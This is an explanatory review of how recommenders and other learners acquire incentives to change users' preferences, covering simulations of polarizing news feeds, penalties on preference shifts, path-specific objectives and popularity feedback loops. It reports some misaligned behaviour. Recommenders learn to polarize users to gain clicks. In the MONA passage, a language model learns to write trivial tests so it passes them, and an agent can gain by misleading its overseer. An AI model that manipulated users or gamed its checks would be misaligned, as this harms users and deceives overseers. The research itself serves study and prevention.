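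Such a learner also cannot settle into permanent cooperation. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study environments whose rewards may depend on the agent's policy. They prove that an agent which learns the values of actions can converge only to a policy whose actions are the best ones for an agent following that policy. Constant cooperation does not meet this condition, since an agent that always cooperates could gain by defecting. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) takes this limit as a reason to design agents that evaluate whole policies more directly. That is an improvement if the aim is reward, but it restores the incentive to influence later data, which is a problem if the learner is meant to ignore that influence. Population-based training already does something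 close to evaluating whole policies.

### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which trains N learners in N copies of the environment and moves each learner to the next copy after every step. If N is larger than the selection interval, no learner returns to a copy before the next selection. When a learner gives up reward to improve its environment, the next learner to arrive therefore gets the benefit.

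In population-based training, swapping withholds the benefit of cooperating and also makes a cooperator less likely to survive, because selection depends on relative scores and the cooperator helps a rival. With swapping, the five-learner example has the opposite outcome. A defector that follows a cooperator earns 0.5, the highest possible reward, and a cooperator that follows a defector earns −1, the lowest. As long as both kinds remain in the rotation, such pairs keep appearing, and the procedure replaces cooperators with copies of defectors until no cooperators are left.

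Swapping brought the results of both unit tests back close to what they were without an outer procedure. Q-learning also no longer mostly cooperated in any run, because a learner's current move was no longer connected to the previous move in its new environment. The main exception was with ten learners and selection at every step, when learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

### A news site whose readers drift in any case

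The unit tests show that an outer procedure can reveal an incentive, but they don't include anything like an audience. Krueger and colleagues therefore simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, a recommender puts one type of article in the top position, and the reader clicks on an article. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict the click.

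The type of reader shown the top article becomes more interested in its topic, whatever that is, and more likely to return in proportion to its existing interest. Both changes happen whether or not anything rewards them. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of reader. A recommender trained only by gradient descent also causes drift here, and that drift is a mechanical feedback loop by construction.

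The experiment compared this drift with the results of population-based training, using 20 learners, selection on accuracy every ten steps, and 20 trials with matching random seeds. The procedure only copied successful learners and did not tune hyperparameters. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, the audience narrowed faster, and readers' interests changed faster and further.

A faster learner might cause more drift just by finding out sooner what readers like. Krueger and colleagues therefore also compared population-based training with the baseline at equal accuracy. Population-based training produced less drift below about 60 per cent accuracy, but above that level it produced more, both in who used the site and in their interests. They take this to mean that only fairly strong learners can pick up on the incentive once selection reveals it.

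That is plausible, but the comparison is less clean than in the unit tests. A narrower audience is easier to predict, so accuracy is partly a result of drift. Recommenders with equal accuracy may also have reached it at different points in training. Selecting recommenders by their accuracy on a fixed sample of the original readers would be a better control, since a recommender could not improve that score by changing its audience. The findings also held only when the reader types began in roughly equal numbers and the audience changed faster than individual interests did.

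Context swapping failed in this environment. Combined with population-based training, it had no clear effect on the speed or extent of the drift, and without population-based training it mainly slowed learning. In the unit tests, every copy of the environment poses the same problem, so a learner can move between copies without losing anything. Here, the simulated audiences start out identical but soon diverge, so a recommender that has adapted to one must then serve another with different interests. Krueger and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for such cases. Even if it had removed the incentive completely, the baseline drift would have remained, because readers' interests grow with exposure no matter which recommender provides it.

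### Language models and the choice between finished systems

The unit tests evaluate training procedures, so they are awkward to apply to a finished language model. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a post by one of the original researchers, proposes two ways to test such a model with the prisoner's dilemma. A tester could explain the game in a prompt, but the result might depend heavily on the wording, and the model might cooperate only because it imitates people who plan ahead. The tester could instead fine-tune the model in the game on immediate rewards alone. Cooperation after that would be much more worrying, though a capable model might recognize the test from its training data. The post reports no results.

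Tests of whether language models "plan ahead" often don't measure whether a model gives up accuracy now to make its target easier later. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) compared ordinary training with a myopic version, in which the loss on a later word cannot shape the computations made at earlier words. The comparison suggested that small models such as GPT-2 prepare little information for later use and larger models prepare more. This preparation doesn't change the targets, because the training text stays the same whatever the model predicts.

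A discussion under *steering behaviour testing for non myopia in language models* makes the same distinction. A model that anticipates "orangutan" in order to choose between "a" and "an" is still minimizing its loss on the next word. The proposed test is meant to detect a model that accepts a worse prediction of the next word to make later predictions easier. The model is given two phrases that both begin with neutral words, but one ends offensively. The test measures whether the model avoids the offensive phrase more when it expects to repeat the whole phrase. One commenter objected that any competent model would show this bias, so the test might not distinguish the two cases.

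For systems already in use, the more direct lesson is that how developers choose between them could reveal an incentive to set up later rewards. *MONA* (2025) proposes training an agent to optimize only the immediate step, using an overseer's approval in place of the agent's own foresight. Its causal analysis finds that the agent then has no such incentive, although it can still gain by misleading the overseer. That analysis covers only the agent's own objective. If a developer trained several such agents and kept the one with the best long-run results, the choice could reveal the incentive again.

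Selection between models is routine. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how developers of language models usually end up with several candidate versions and may choose which one to release by its position on a public leaderboard. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) counts the choices of developers, consumers and regulators as selection pressures on AI models, in addition to gradient descent. But selection between models reveals a predictability incentive only if each model is scored on data that it has had time to change. Accuracy on a fixed test set therefore can't reveal one, because the models don't affect the test data. A month-long A/B test can, if each recommender serves its own group of users and the platform keeps the one that predicted its users' clicks most accurately.

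## Simulated news recommenders that change their users' opinions

Population-based training gave learners credit for later effects that their own objective ignored. Reinforcement learning over a long horizon puts those effects into the objective. It trains a recommender to maximize clicks over a whole session or longer, so a recommendation that loses a click now can still raise the total if it changes the reader in a way that brings more clicks later.

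### How a later click counts towards an earlier recommendation

Write rₜ for the reward at step t, which is usually 1 for a click and 0 for no click. A long-horizon recommender learns to maximize the expected value of

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ sets the weight given to later clicks. If γ is 0, the recommender is myopic. In the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, γ is 0.999, so a click 20 recommendations later counts for 98 per cent as much as an immediate one.

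Their recommender uses Q-learning, like one of the learners in the prisoner's dilemma, but it also counts future rewards. After making recommendation a in situation s, it moves its estimate of that choice's value, Q(s, a), towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

This is the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best recommendation in the new situation, s′. Over many sessions, the value of a situation that brings many clicks passes back, one step at a time, to the recommendations that led to it.

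Kasirzadeh and Evans trace two routes from a recommendation to a reward:

- recommendation → click → reward
- recommendation → changed preference → later click → later reward

Designers want a recommender to earn reward by recommending what users already prefer. Training it to maximize total reward over a long period also reinforces changing users' preferences in ways that increase later reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans call this "user tampering".

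Preferences matter here even though the recommender never observes them. Suppose two students, Alice and Bob, have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends appear in the photographs. The recommender has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics next. Recommendations may change the preferences behind this difference.

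The recommender can exploit this without representing preferences. In the simulation, a situation consists of six counts: how many left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles the user has received, and how many of each the user has clicked. If a pattern of counts tends to precede more clicks, the estimates rise for the recommendations that produce that pattern.

### Three news sources and thirty recommendations

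Each session consists of 30 recommendations, and each recommendation comes from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. There are five types of user, who start with these chances of clicking on an article:

| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
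| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

When a left-wing user receives a right-wing article, the simulation multiplies the user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1. It does the same to a right-wing user's chance of clicking on right-wing articles when that user receives a left-wing one. Centrists' chances of clicking do not change. The simulation caps every chance at 0.75, because Kasirzadeh and Evans thought it unrealistic for users to end up clicking on everything from their own side.

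A recommender can get more clicks by polarizing a user. Suppose that the factor is always 1.1 and that the recommender already knows a user to be strongly left-wing. Thirty left-wing articles would bring 12 clicks on average. Replacing the first with a right-wing article loses 0.3 expected clicks but adds 0.04 to the chance of a click on every later left-wing article, so it raises the expected total if at least eight of them follow. The best plan is to show seven right-wing articles and then 23 left-wing ones, which brings about 18 clicks.

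The actual recommender had to infer each user's type. Kasirzadeh and Evans evaluated the trained policy in 10,000 sessions with each type of user. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the session on left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, although these users seldom clicked on them, and then it showed mainly left-wing articles for the rest of the session. With right-wing users, the pattern was the same but with left and right swapped. The same three phases appeared with users who were not in the training set, including two with more extreme views.

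The recommender skipped the polarizing phase with the centrist and followed that user's initial preferences. This is the experiment's most informative result, because the centrist is the only one of the five users whom recommendations cannot change.

A simple baseline earned a similar total reward. It recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with the source that had the highest click rate so far. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that repeated training runs kept producing the polarizing policy when a cruder policy did about as well. But the baseline also benefits from polarization, as they partly acknowledge, because about a third of its random recommendations come from the opposing side. If it settled on left-wing articles after the random phase, it would get about 13 clicks from the strongly left-wing user with a factor of 1.1, compared with 10 if opinions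 were fixed. Its similar score doesn't show how well a recommender could do without changing anyone's opinions.

Kasirzadeh and Evans define exploitation by comparison with a policy trained in a world where the recommender cannot influence preferences, but they did not train such a policy. They could have done so by setting the factor to 1 and training again. Instead, they compared the learned policy only with the baseline and a random recommender. Their conclusion is still very likely right, because if opinions were fixed, showing a left-wing user a long run of right-wing articles after the profiling phase would bring the recommender few clicks and little new information. They did not measure how much of the early variety serves to profile users and how much serves to polarize them.

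Kasirzadeh and Evans based their polarization rule on studies of social media in which exposure to opposing views made people more polarized. In their version, this polarization always raises later clicks and never drives a user away, so the rule itself gives the recommender a way to gain clicks by polarizing users. The experiment therefore shows that a standard learner will find such an opportunity when one exists, but not whether one exists with real readers.

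The experiment is also about engagement more than predictability. The recommender is rewarded when a user clicks, but not for predicting clicks correctly. As the strongly left-wing user's chance of clicking rises from 0.40 to 0.50, the outcome becomes harder to predict, because its uncertainty, p(1 − p), rises from 0.24 to 0.25. The outcome is easier to predict than at the start only once the chance exceeds 0.60. The users don't become alike either, since left-wing and right-wing users move further apart.

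### Long-horizon, myopic and random recommenders on the same users

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) built a simulation that rewards predictability itself. Preferences and content are directions on a circle. Engagement with an item is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's preference, so it is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for opposites. At each step the recommender offers a mix of items and the user picks one. The user's preference then drifts towards the preferences they expect the feed to satisfy, and users overestimate how much future feeds will resemble the most common items in the current one.

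Users choose more consistently in some parts of the circle than in others, with a low peak of consistency at 80 degrees and a much higher one at 270 degrees. If offered an even mix of all content, a user at 80 degrees would have an average engagement of about 0.45 and a user at 270 degrees about 0.86, because the second user picks close matches more reliably. A recommender that can move users to 270 degrees therefore gets more engagement from them by making their choices less random.

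All users started near 130 degrees. The long-horizon recommender, with γ at 0.99, drove their preferences to one spot. A myopic recommender, identical except that γ was 0, pushed them the same way but less strongly. Under a random recommender, which offered the same even mix every time, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted towards the other peak.

Total engagement was 7.49 for the long-horizon system and 5.71 for the myopic one. Carroll and colleagues also scored the same choices by users' initial preferences. On that measure the myopic system scored 1.99 and the long-horizon system scored −0.08, so the long-horizon system's users were choosing items that, on average, would not have appealed to them at the start.

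The myopic result is evidence against blaming incentives alone for the change in users' preferences. In this simulation the user picks an item before the preference changes, so a myopic recommender isn't rewarded for the change. It still moved users in the same direction as the long-horizon system. This happened through a mechanical feedback loop in which the recommender offered what suited users at the time, they adapted to their feed, and the next feed suited the adapted preference. The extra movement under the long-horizon system is evidence of an incentive, but setting γ to 0 would remove only that extra movement.

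*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) gives an even simpler case. Each user's opinion is a number between 0 and 1, and a fixed feedback rule pushes users above 0.5 towards one extreme and users below it towards the other. The paper's countermeasure, examined with 100 simulated users over 30 steps, is to occasionally show people content that differs from their opinion. In the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, the same countermeasure would polarize users further, because opposing content hardens their opinions. Neither simulation can show which remedy would help real readers, because both are built on assumptions about how readers respond.

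*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that a short horizon can also create an incentive of its own. Clickbait raises clicks immediately but erodes users' trust later. A myopic recommender will always choose it, whereas one with a longer horizon can learn that the lost trust outweighs the extra clicks. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

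### Penalizing departures from a trusted course

Carroll and colleagues keep the horizon long and penalize the recommender for moving preferences away from a course that designers trust. That course can be for preferences to stay where they started, or to follow what the paper calls natural preference shifts, the changes that would occur under the random recommender.

The penalty compares how much the chosen items appeal to users now with how much they would have appealed to the same users on the trusted course. Suppose a user has moved from 130 to 270 degrees and picks an item at 270. The item's engagement is 1 under the user's current preference but −0.77 under the initial one, so the penalty for that choice is 1.77.

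Let R be total engagement by current preferences, R₀ the total for the same items by initial preferences, and Rₙ the total by preferences under the random recommender. With penalty weights v and w, the objective becomes

R − v(R − R₀) − w(R − Rₙ) = (1 − v − w)R + vR₀ + wRₙ

If v and w are both one-third, all three totals have equal weight, as they did in the experiment. The system then does best with items that suit the user's current tastes, their earlier tastes, and the tastes they would have developed under the random feed.

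| Score | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic with penalty | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (R) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences (R₀) | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommender (Rₙ) | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Carroll and colleagues use the sum as their safety metric. By this measure, the long-horizon recommender is 35 per cent worse than the myopic one, which is 40 per cent worse than the long-horizon recommender with the penalty. The penalized system was trained on this sum, which makes the 40 per cent gap less impressive. The 35 per cent gap is better evidence because the other two systems were not trained on it.

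The penalty reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss of almost 30 per cent, though Carroll and colleagues call it slight. This left engagement lower than under the ordinary myopic system, which a commercial service would probably not accept. The penalty worked better with a long horizon than a short one. A myopic system cannot plan to avoid future penalties, and Carroll and colleagues describe its behaviour under the penalty as somewhat arbitrary.

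On a real platform nobody can read users' preferences, so the method has to estimate them:

1. Collect records of what earlier recommenders offered and what users chose.
2. Train a model to infer each user's changing preferences from these records, given an assumption about how preferences lead to choices.
3. Use the model to simulate users under a new recommender before its release.
4. Simulate the same users on the trusted course, and compute the penalty from the difference.

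Carroll and colleagues tested this procedure on 10,000 simulated histories of ten steps each. When they trained recommenders on the learned model, the penalized one again scored higher, with a true sum of 15.52 against 3.36 for the unpenalized one. The learned model ranked the two correctly, but it estimated the unpenalized system's score at 7.17, more than double its true value, which made the more harmful system look much safer than it was. They also chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and they note that not every real setting will be like that.

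### Giving no credit for reward gained through changed preferences

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) remove the reward for changing preferences but do not penalize the change itself. Their method is for "delicate state", which is any part of the world, such as political beliefs, that deliberate influence can easily harm and for which designers cannot easily specify a goal.

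Let Z(a) be the way a user's preferences develop after recommendation a, and let d be a default recommendation. Ordinary training scores recommendation a by the rewards that follow when preferences develop as Z(a). A path-specific objective scores it by the rewards that would follow if preferences developed as Z(d) instead. This score still counts reward that the recommendation earns in every other way, but excludes any gain that depends on changing the user's preferences.

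In the political simulation, such an objective would make the polarizing phase pointless. The recommender would still lose most of an immediate click, on average, by showing a right-wing article to a left-wing user, but the objective would not reward it for making that user more likely to click on left-wing articles later.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. The agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent does so and takes the short path. The path-specific agent evaluates the short path as if the person were still standing there, finds it worthless and goes the long way. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the path-specific agent takes the short path, because it adapts to changes in the delicate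 state but has no reason to cause them.

Designers can choose the default course of users' preferences in three ways. They can simulate what would happen under a policy they trust, such as random recommendation. They can write down a rule for how preferences usually develop. Or they can hold preferences at a fixed value, such as the initial one.

Farquhar and colleagues tried all three in the simulated news site that Krueger and colleagues had built, using 100 random seeds. Population-based training still copied the most successful recommenders, but it now scored them as if readers' interests had followed the default course. All three versions slowed the drift in interests by a similar amount, though the simulated random policy slowed it slightly more than the others. Accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15 per cent longer. Context swapping slowed the drift at first, but eventually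 made the recommenders more accurate and so caused more drift.

None of the versions stopped the drift caused by exposure alone. Even completely random recommendations caused some drift, and an accurate recommender causes more, whatever its incentives, because it shows each reader the same topic more often. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that their method is safe only where the delicate state is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They think this is hard to prove for any real system.

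Farquhar and colleagues deliberately left another incentive in place. They treated readers' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, reasoning that a site may fairly win loyal readers by serving them well. The recommenders could therefore still gain if predictable readers came back more often, and the makeup of the audience changed as fast as before. Whether that is a fault depends on a moral choice about which influences are acceptable, which the method requires designers to make before training begins.

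When effects unfold over several steps, no experiment on real users can isolate the part of a reward that came through changed preferences. Designers need a simulation or further assumptions to estimate it, so in practice this remedy depends on a good model of users as much as the penalty does.

### The objection that no course of preference change is neutral

Both remedies depend on knowing how preferences would have developed without the recommender's influence. Kasirzadeh and Evans doubt that anyone understands natural preference change well enough. In their example, someone becomes interested in politics independently of the recommender. A system that relied on an old model of this person's interests would keep showing them too little politics.

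Carroll and colleagues accept that the random recommender is an imperfect stand-in for natural preference change. Their ideal is how people's preferences would change if they could see and process all content for themselves. A random feed only approximates this, by taking the choice of content away from the recommender. In their simulation, the random feed also moved people's preferences, towards 80 degrees.

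Carroll and colleagues argue in their later paper that a baseline can mislead even when everyone knows exactly what it is. Suppose Bob already believes conspiracy theories when training begins. A system that judges every outcome by his initial preferences will try to keep him a believer and will draw him back if he starts to doubt. Similarly, suppose Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial preferences will push him into poetry and so change those preferences. A stricter rule would forbid any departure from how preferences would develop without the system, but in most of the paper's examples, the only policy that satisfies this rule is to do nothing.

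Farquhar and colleagues prove that their objective removes the incentive to control preferences. Derek's case seems to contradict this because the 2024 paper defines an incentive more broadly. For Farquhar and colleagues, an incentive exists only if the system gains through the changed preference. The 2024 paper counts any case in which every optimal policy changes preferences, even as a side effect. Derek's dislike of poetry brings the system no reward, so his case involves an incentive only in the broader sense.

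This difference also gives the best reply to the objection. The default course removes the incentive as long as it is independent of the recommendation under evaluation, even if it is neither neutral nor accurate. A bad default will still lead to worse recommendations, as it would for the person who has taken up politics, but the recommender gains nothing by changing the user. The same reply doesn't work for the penalty, which pulls the system towards items that suit the trusted course, even when that course is bad.

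Carroll and colleagues make a more modest case for the penalty. They present the trusted course as a cautious warning line and admit that it will sometimes penalize harmless changes. Using two courses hedges between them. They add that training a system on engagement alone is already a choice about how to treat changes of preference, since it penalizes none of them.

The 2024 paper also proposes allowing influence when every set of preferences the user could come to hold would favour the result over inaction. This would permit some teaching or therapy without anyone having to say which preferences are the right ones. It would also rule out a lot, because influence would be blocked if even one of those sets didn't favour the result. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, prefer an influence budget, a limit on how far a system may move preferences from where a baseline policy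 would take them. They think the right baseline depends on the context, and they don't test the budget.

### Related tests from 2025 and 2026

*MONA* is the closest recent test of withholding credit for later reward, though it used language models and a small grid world instead of recommenders. In one task, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and part of its reward depended on passing its own tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write trivial tests. When each step was credited only with its own reward, the model received less measured reward but wrote better programs, as judged by separate tests it could not influence. The protection failed when the overseer's approval of a step depended on the step's actual results, because later outcomes then affected the reward for earlier steps. A recommender would have the same weakness if its overseer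 judged recommendations by users' later clicks.

Users may also limit a recommender's influence themselves. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models people who notice that their opinions are drifting from where they began and respond by clicking less. This resembles the penalty, except that the user applies it instead of the designer, and it works only for people who can tell that they have changed.

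Some developers want to influence users. *ProRL* (2026) trains recommenders to lead users towards an item the platform has chosen, through a series of intermediate items they will accept. It estimates users' responses with a simulator trained on past behaviour, much as Carroll and colleagues do to prevent such shifts. For live systems, there is little evidence that long-horizon training gains from changing users. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a video service where a refinement of such training raised watch time by 0.85 per cent, but notes that the developers did not isolate any gain from changes in users' later state.

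## Recommenders that make users alike while their tastes stay fixed

In the simulations of political news, a recommender gained clicks by changing users' opinions. People's behaviour can also converge while their tastes stay the same, because their choices depend partly on what a service shows them. In the simplest case, a service displays popular songs prominently, so more people see them and some play them too.

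*Taming Recommendation Bias with Causal Intervention on Evolving Personal Popularity* (2025) traces popularity bias to skewed data, in which a few items account for most interactions, and to amplification, in which a recommender shows popular items even more often than their share of the data justifies. However, "popularity bias" has no single accepted meaning. Schirmer and colleagues point out that researchers often use the same measures for separate concerns, such as fairness to items, diversity and novelty, and compare results without saying which one they mean.

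### Two equally good songs

Suppose a site offers two songs that visitors like equally. It shows each visitor one of them, and the chance of showing a song equals its share of all clicks so far. Each song starts with one click, so the first new click is equally likely to go to either. If song A gets it, A has two of the three clicks, and its chance of getting the next one is two-thirds. If A gets that one too, its chance rises to three-quarters. The probability that the same song gets the first three new clicks is therefore one-half, compared with one-quarter if the site always gave both songs an equal chance.

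Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn, after a game in which a player draws a ball from an urn and puts it back with another of the same colour. By the time the songs have 100 clicks between them, A is equally likely to have any number from 1 to 99, so the leading song has about 75 on average. If users chose at random, a split more uneven than 60 to 40 would be rare. An early lead also tends to last, because the first new click moves a song's share by 17 percentage points and the hundredth moves it by less than one.

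The urn has no learner and no loss function, yet the next click becomes easier to predict. The click's uncertainty, p(1 − p), falls from 0.25 at the start to an average of about 0.17 after 100 clicks. But nobody could have predicted at the start which song would lead.

Such accidents can happen even when items differ in quality. *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets* (2022) uses an urn model in which popular items are more likely to reach the user, who picks the best of those shown. The process can have several stable rankings, only one of which orders the items by quality.

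### A music market with eight histories

In a real market, nobody can rerun history to see whether a different song would have become the hit. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, addressed this by running several copies of a market at once. Their 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. The experiment involved no AI.

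Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others were randomly assigned to one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song began with no downloads. In one experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In another, participants in the eight worlds saw the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, much as a simple popularity recommender would arrange them.

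In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently, and the inequality was greater when songs were ordered by popularity. Success also became harder to predict, as a song's share of downloads differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. The best songs, judged by the independent group's downloads, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible.

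Random assignment gave the worlds similar mixes of taste, and each person took part only once, so differences in taste cannot explain why different songs became hits in different worlds. Salganik and colleagues argue that no amount of knowledge about the songs or the listeners would remove this unpredictability. Popularity feedback therefore made each world's market more concentrated and its hits harder to predict.

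Burghardt and Lerman (2022), in *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops*, found a similar instability with a recommender. They repeatedly retrained it on the choices of simulated users, whose underlying preferences came from a separate model. An item's popularity varied widely from one run to the next.

### Why sparse data favour popular items before any retraining

A recommender can favour popular items even if it trains only once, on data that its own recommendations haven't affected. Most users have tried only a tiny part of the catalogue, so the table of who chose what is nearly empty, and only popular items have plenty of data.

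Suppose 160 of the 200 people who tried one song liked it, and 4 of the 5 people who tried another liked it. Both songs have an approval rate of 80 per cent. To avoid relying too much on small samples, the service adds ten imaginary listeners to each song, five who like it and five who don't. The popular song then scores 165/210, or 79 per cent, and the obscure one scores 9/15, or 60 per cent. This adjustment is reasonable for each song separately, but across a catalogue it pushes popular songs above equally good obscure ones.

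Compression has a similar effect. Matrix factorization, a standard method, describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers and combines the two lists to predict the user's interest in the item. Very short lists can capture only the strongest patterns in the data, and the strongest is usually overall popularity. *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?* (2024) found that shortening the lists increased the proportion of popular films in recommendations based on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings.

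*When Collaborative Filtering is not Collaborative* (2023) proves a related result for principal component analysis, another way of compressing data. It assumes that the number of people who choose each unpopular item stays below a fixed limit. As the number of users grows, unpopular items drop out of the predictions entirely, and a user's predicted interest in a popular item comes to depend only on that user's history with that item.

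### When niche users stop coming back

These weaknesses become part of a feedback loop if people respond to poor recommendations by staying away. *Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) models a service with mainstream and niche users whose tastes never change. The recommender guesses which kind of user each visitor is and offers matching content. A correct guess makes users of that kind visit more often, and a wrong guess makes them visit less. The recommender keeps adjusting to reduce its error on whoever visits. As niche users come less often, they contribute less data, and the recommender may serve them worse.

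If the recommender has trouble telling the groups apart, niche users begin to drift away when the mainstream group's share of users is above a threshold, and under a further condition they eventually leave altogether. The threshold can be below one-half. In one simulation it was 35 per cent, and one group left although the two were equally large. The threshold can also move as the mix of visitors changes. In another run, both groups visited more often at first, but then the trend reversed and one of them left.

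Shashidhar and colleagues also analysed about 410 million interactions on a commercial music platform. Nearly half of the users who mostly chose niche items stopped using the service for at least 30 days, compared with about a quarter of those who mostly chose popular ones. This fits the model but does not establish the cause, because people with unusual tastes may leave for other reasons, such as gaps in the catalogue.

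An incentive to make users predictable would favour the same outcome, as it would in Krueger and colleagues' news feed. But the recommender in this model lowers its error only on current visitors and is not rewarded for who comes back. The incentive is present but not revealed, and niche users still leave.

### Mistaking influence for taste

Algorithmic confounding can make users alike even if nobody leaves. In *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022) illustrate this with two film fans who both like drama, though one also likes horror and the other science fiction. By chance, the service first shows both a drama, and both rate it highly. It then shows them more dramas and gets more high ratings. All the ratings are sincere, but the service never learns how the two differ, and both end up watching dramas.

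Chaney and colleagues simulated this process with 100 users, adding ten new items at every time step and averaging the results over ten randomly generated worlds. They report that each simulation ran for 1,000 steps, although the two training schedules they describe last only 100 steps each. Every item has a nearly constant value for each user. Users know 98 per cent of this value on average, but none of it is available to the service.

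At each step, every user picks one item they haven't chosen before. They multiply each item's value, as far as they know it, by a factor for its place in the list, and pick the item with the highest result. For place n the factor is n^(−0.8), which is 1 at the top, 0.57 in second place and 0.16 in tenth. A user picks the tenth item over the first only if its known value to them is more than six times as high. The order of the list therefore affects users' choices but not their tastes.

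Chaney and colleagues compared six recommenders. Four of them learn from users' behaviour:

- The popularity recommender gives everyone the same list, with the most chosen items first.
- Content filtering matches the attributes of items to each user's past choices.
- Social filtering relies on the choices of a user's contacts.
- Matrix factorization looks for patterns in everyone's choices.

The other two served as comparisons. One ranks items at random, and the "ideal" recommender ranks them by their true value to each user.

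To measure how alike two users are, Chaney and colleagues used the Jaccard index:

J = items that both users chose / items that at least one of them chose

If two users have each chosen six items and share three, they have chosen nine different items between them, so J is 3/9, or one-third. J is 0 if they have nothing in common and 1 if their choices are identical. Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the one the recommender represented as most similar. From each pair's J, they subtracted the J that the same pair would have had under the ideal recommender, because users with similar tastes will overlap even when each gets what suits them best.

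In one schedule, users spent 50 steps without a working recommender, then each system trained once and ran for another 50 steps. Similarity among users rose slightly soon after training, then returned to its level under the ideal recommender. In the other, the systems began after ten steps and retrained at each of the remaining 90. Every recommender except the random one made users more alike than the ideal one did, and the difference kept growing.

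The extra similarity brought no corresponding gain in the value users got from their choices. Under all the recommenders, users who did worse relative to the ideal tended to be those who had become most like their nearest neighbour. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people whose tastes don't fit the recommender's simplified description may lose most. Concentration of demand was a separate effect, since matrix factorization and content filtering made users about equally alike, but matrix factorization spread consumption less evenly across items.

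Because tastes are fixed, no recommender in this simulation can get later clicks by changing what people want, as the long-horizon systems did. The recommenders also learn only from past behaviour, and training does not reward them for making later choices easier to predict. Fixed tastes alone would not rule out an incentive to do so, since a recommender could still order its list to make choices more predictable. Fixing tastes also means the simulation cannot show what happens over longer periods, when tastes might adapt to what people consume.

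### How much of the similarity comes from the loop

Comparing a recommender that trains once with one that trains 90 times does not isolate the effect of feedback. The recommender that trains once can suggest only items that existed at the time, and users can choose each item only once, so its influence may fade simply because they run out of its suggestions.

Krauth and colleagues isolate the effect of feedback more directly by comparing a recommender that learns from reactions to its own suggestions with one that learns from reactions to randomly chosen items. In a simulation based on MovieLens, feedback made recommendations more alike across users. But in a version of Chaney and colleagues' simulation, recommendations were more alike when the recommender had learned from randomly chosen items.

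Krauth and colleagues conclude that a model's structure and the amount of data can matter more than feedback. They used only matrix factorization and compared what the system recommended, whereas Chaney and colleagues compared what people chose, so the two results do not directly conflict. But similar recommendations from a retrained system don't by themselves show that a feedback loop caused the similarity.

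The result also depends on how users are paired. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021), an attempt to replicate Chaney and colleagues' results, first paired users by their true tastes and found that matrix factorization and content filtering made them less alike than the ideal recommender did. With the original method, which pairs users whom the system represents as similar, all the recommenders made users more alike than the ideal one did. A system gives similar lists to such users, so this method selects the people whose behaviour the system is most likely to have made alike. Chaney and colleagues also paired users at random, which avoids this problem, and still found that every recommender except the random one made users more alike than the ideal one did. The popularity recommender had the largest effect and content filtering the smallest.

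### Simulated shoppers with real purchase histories

*T-RECS* (2021), a simulation toolkit that includes Chaney and colleagues' experiment, points out that they were not trying to imitate a real platform closely. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, started from purchase histories that Amazon customers had volunteered. They kept 2,191 people and treated 1,561 product categories, such as vitamins, as the items. The recommenders trained on the first six months of real purchases and then retrained every month for two simulated years. For each purchase, a shopper either took an item from a list of 20 recommendations, with a probability called the adoption rate, or chose independently.

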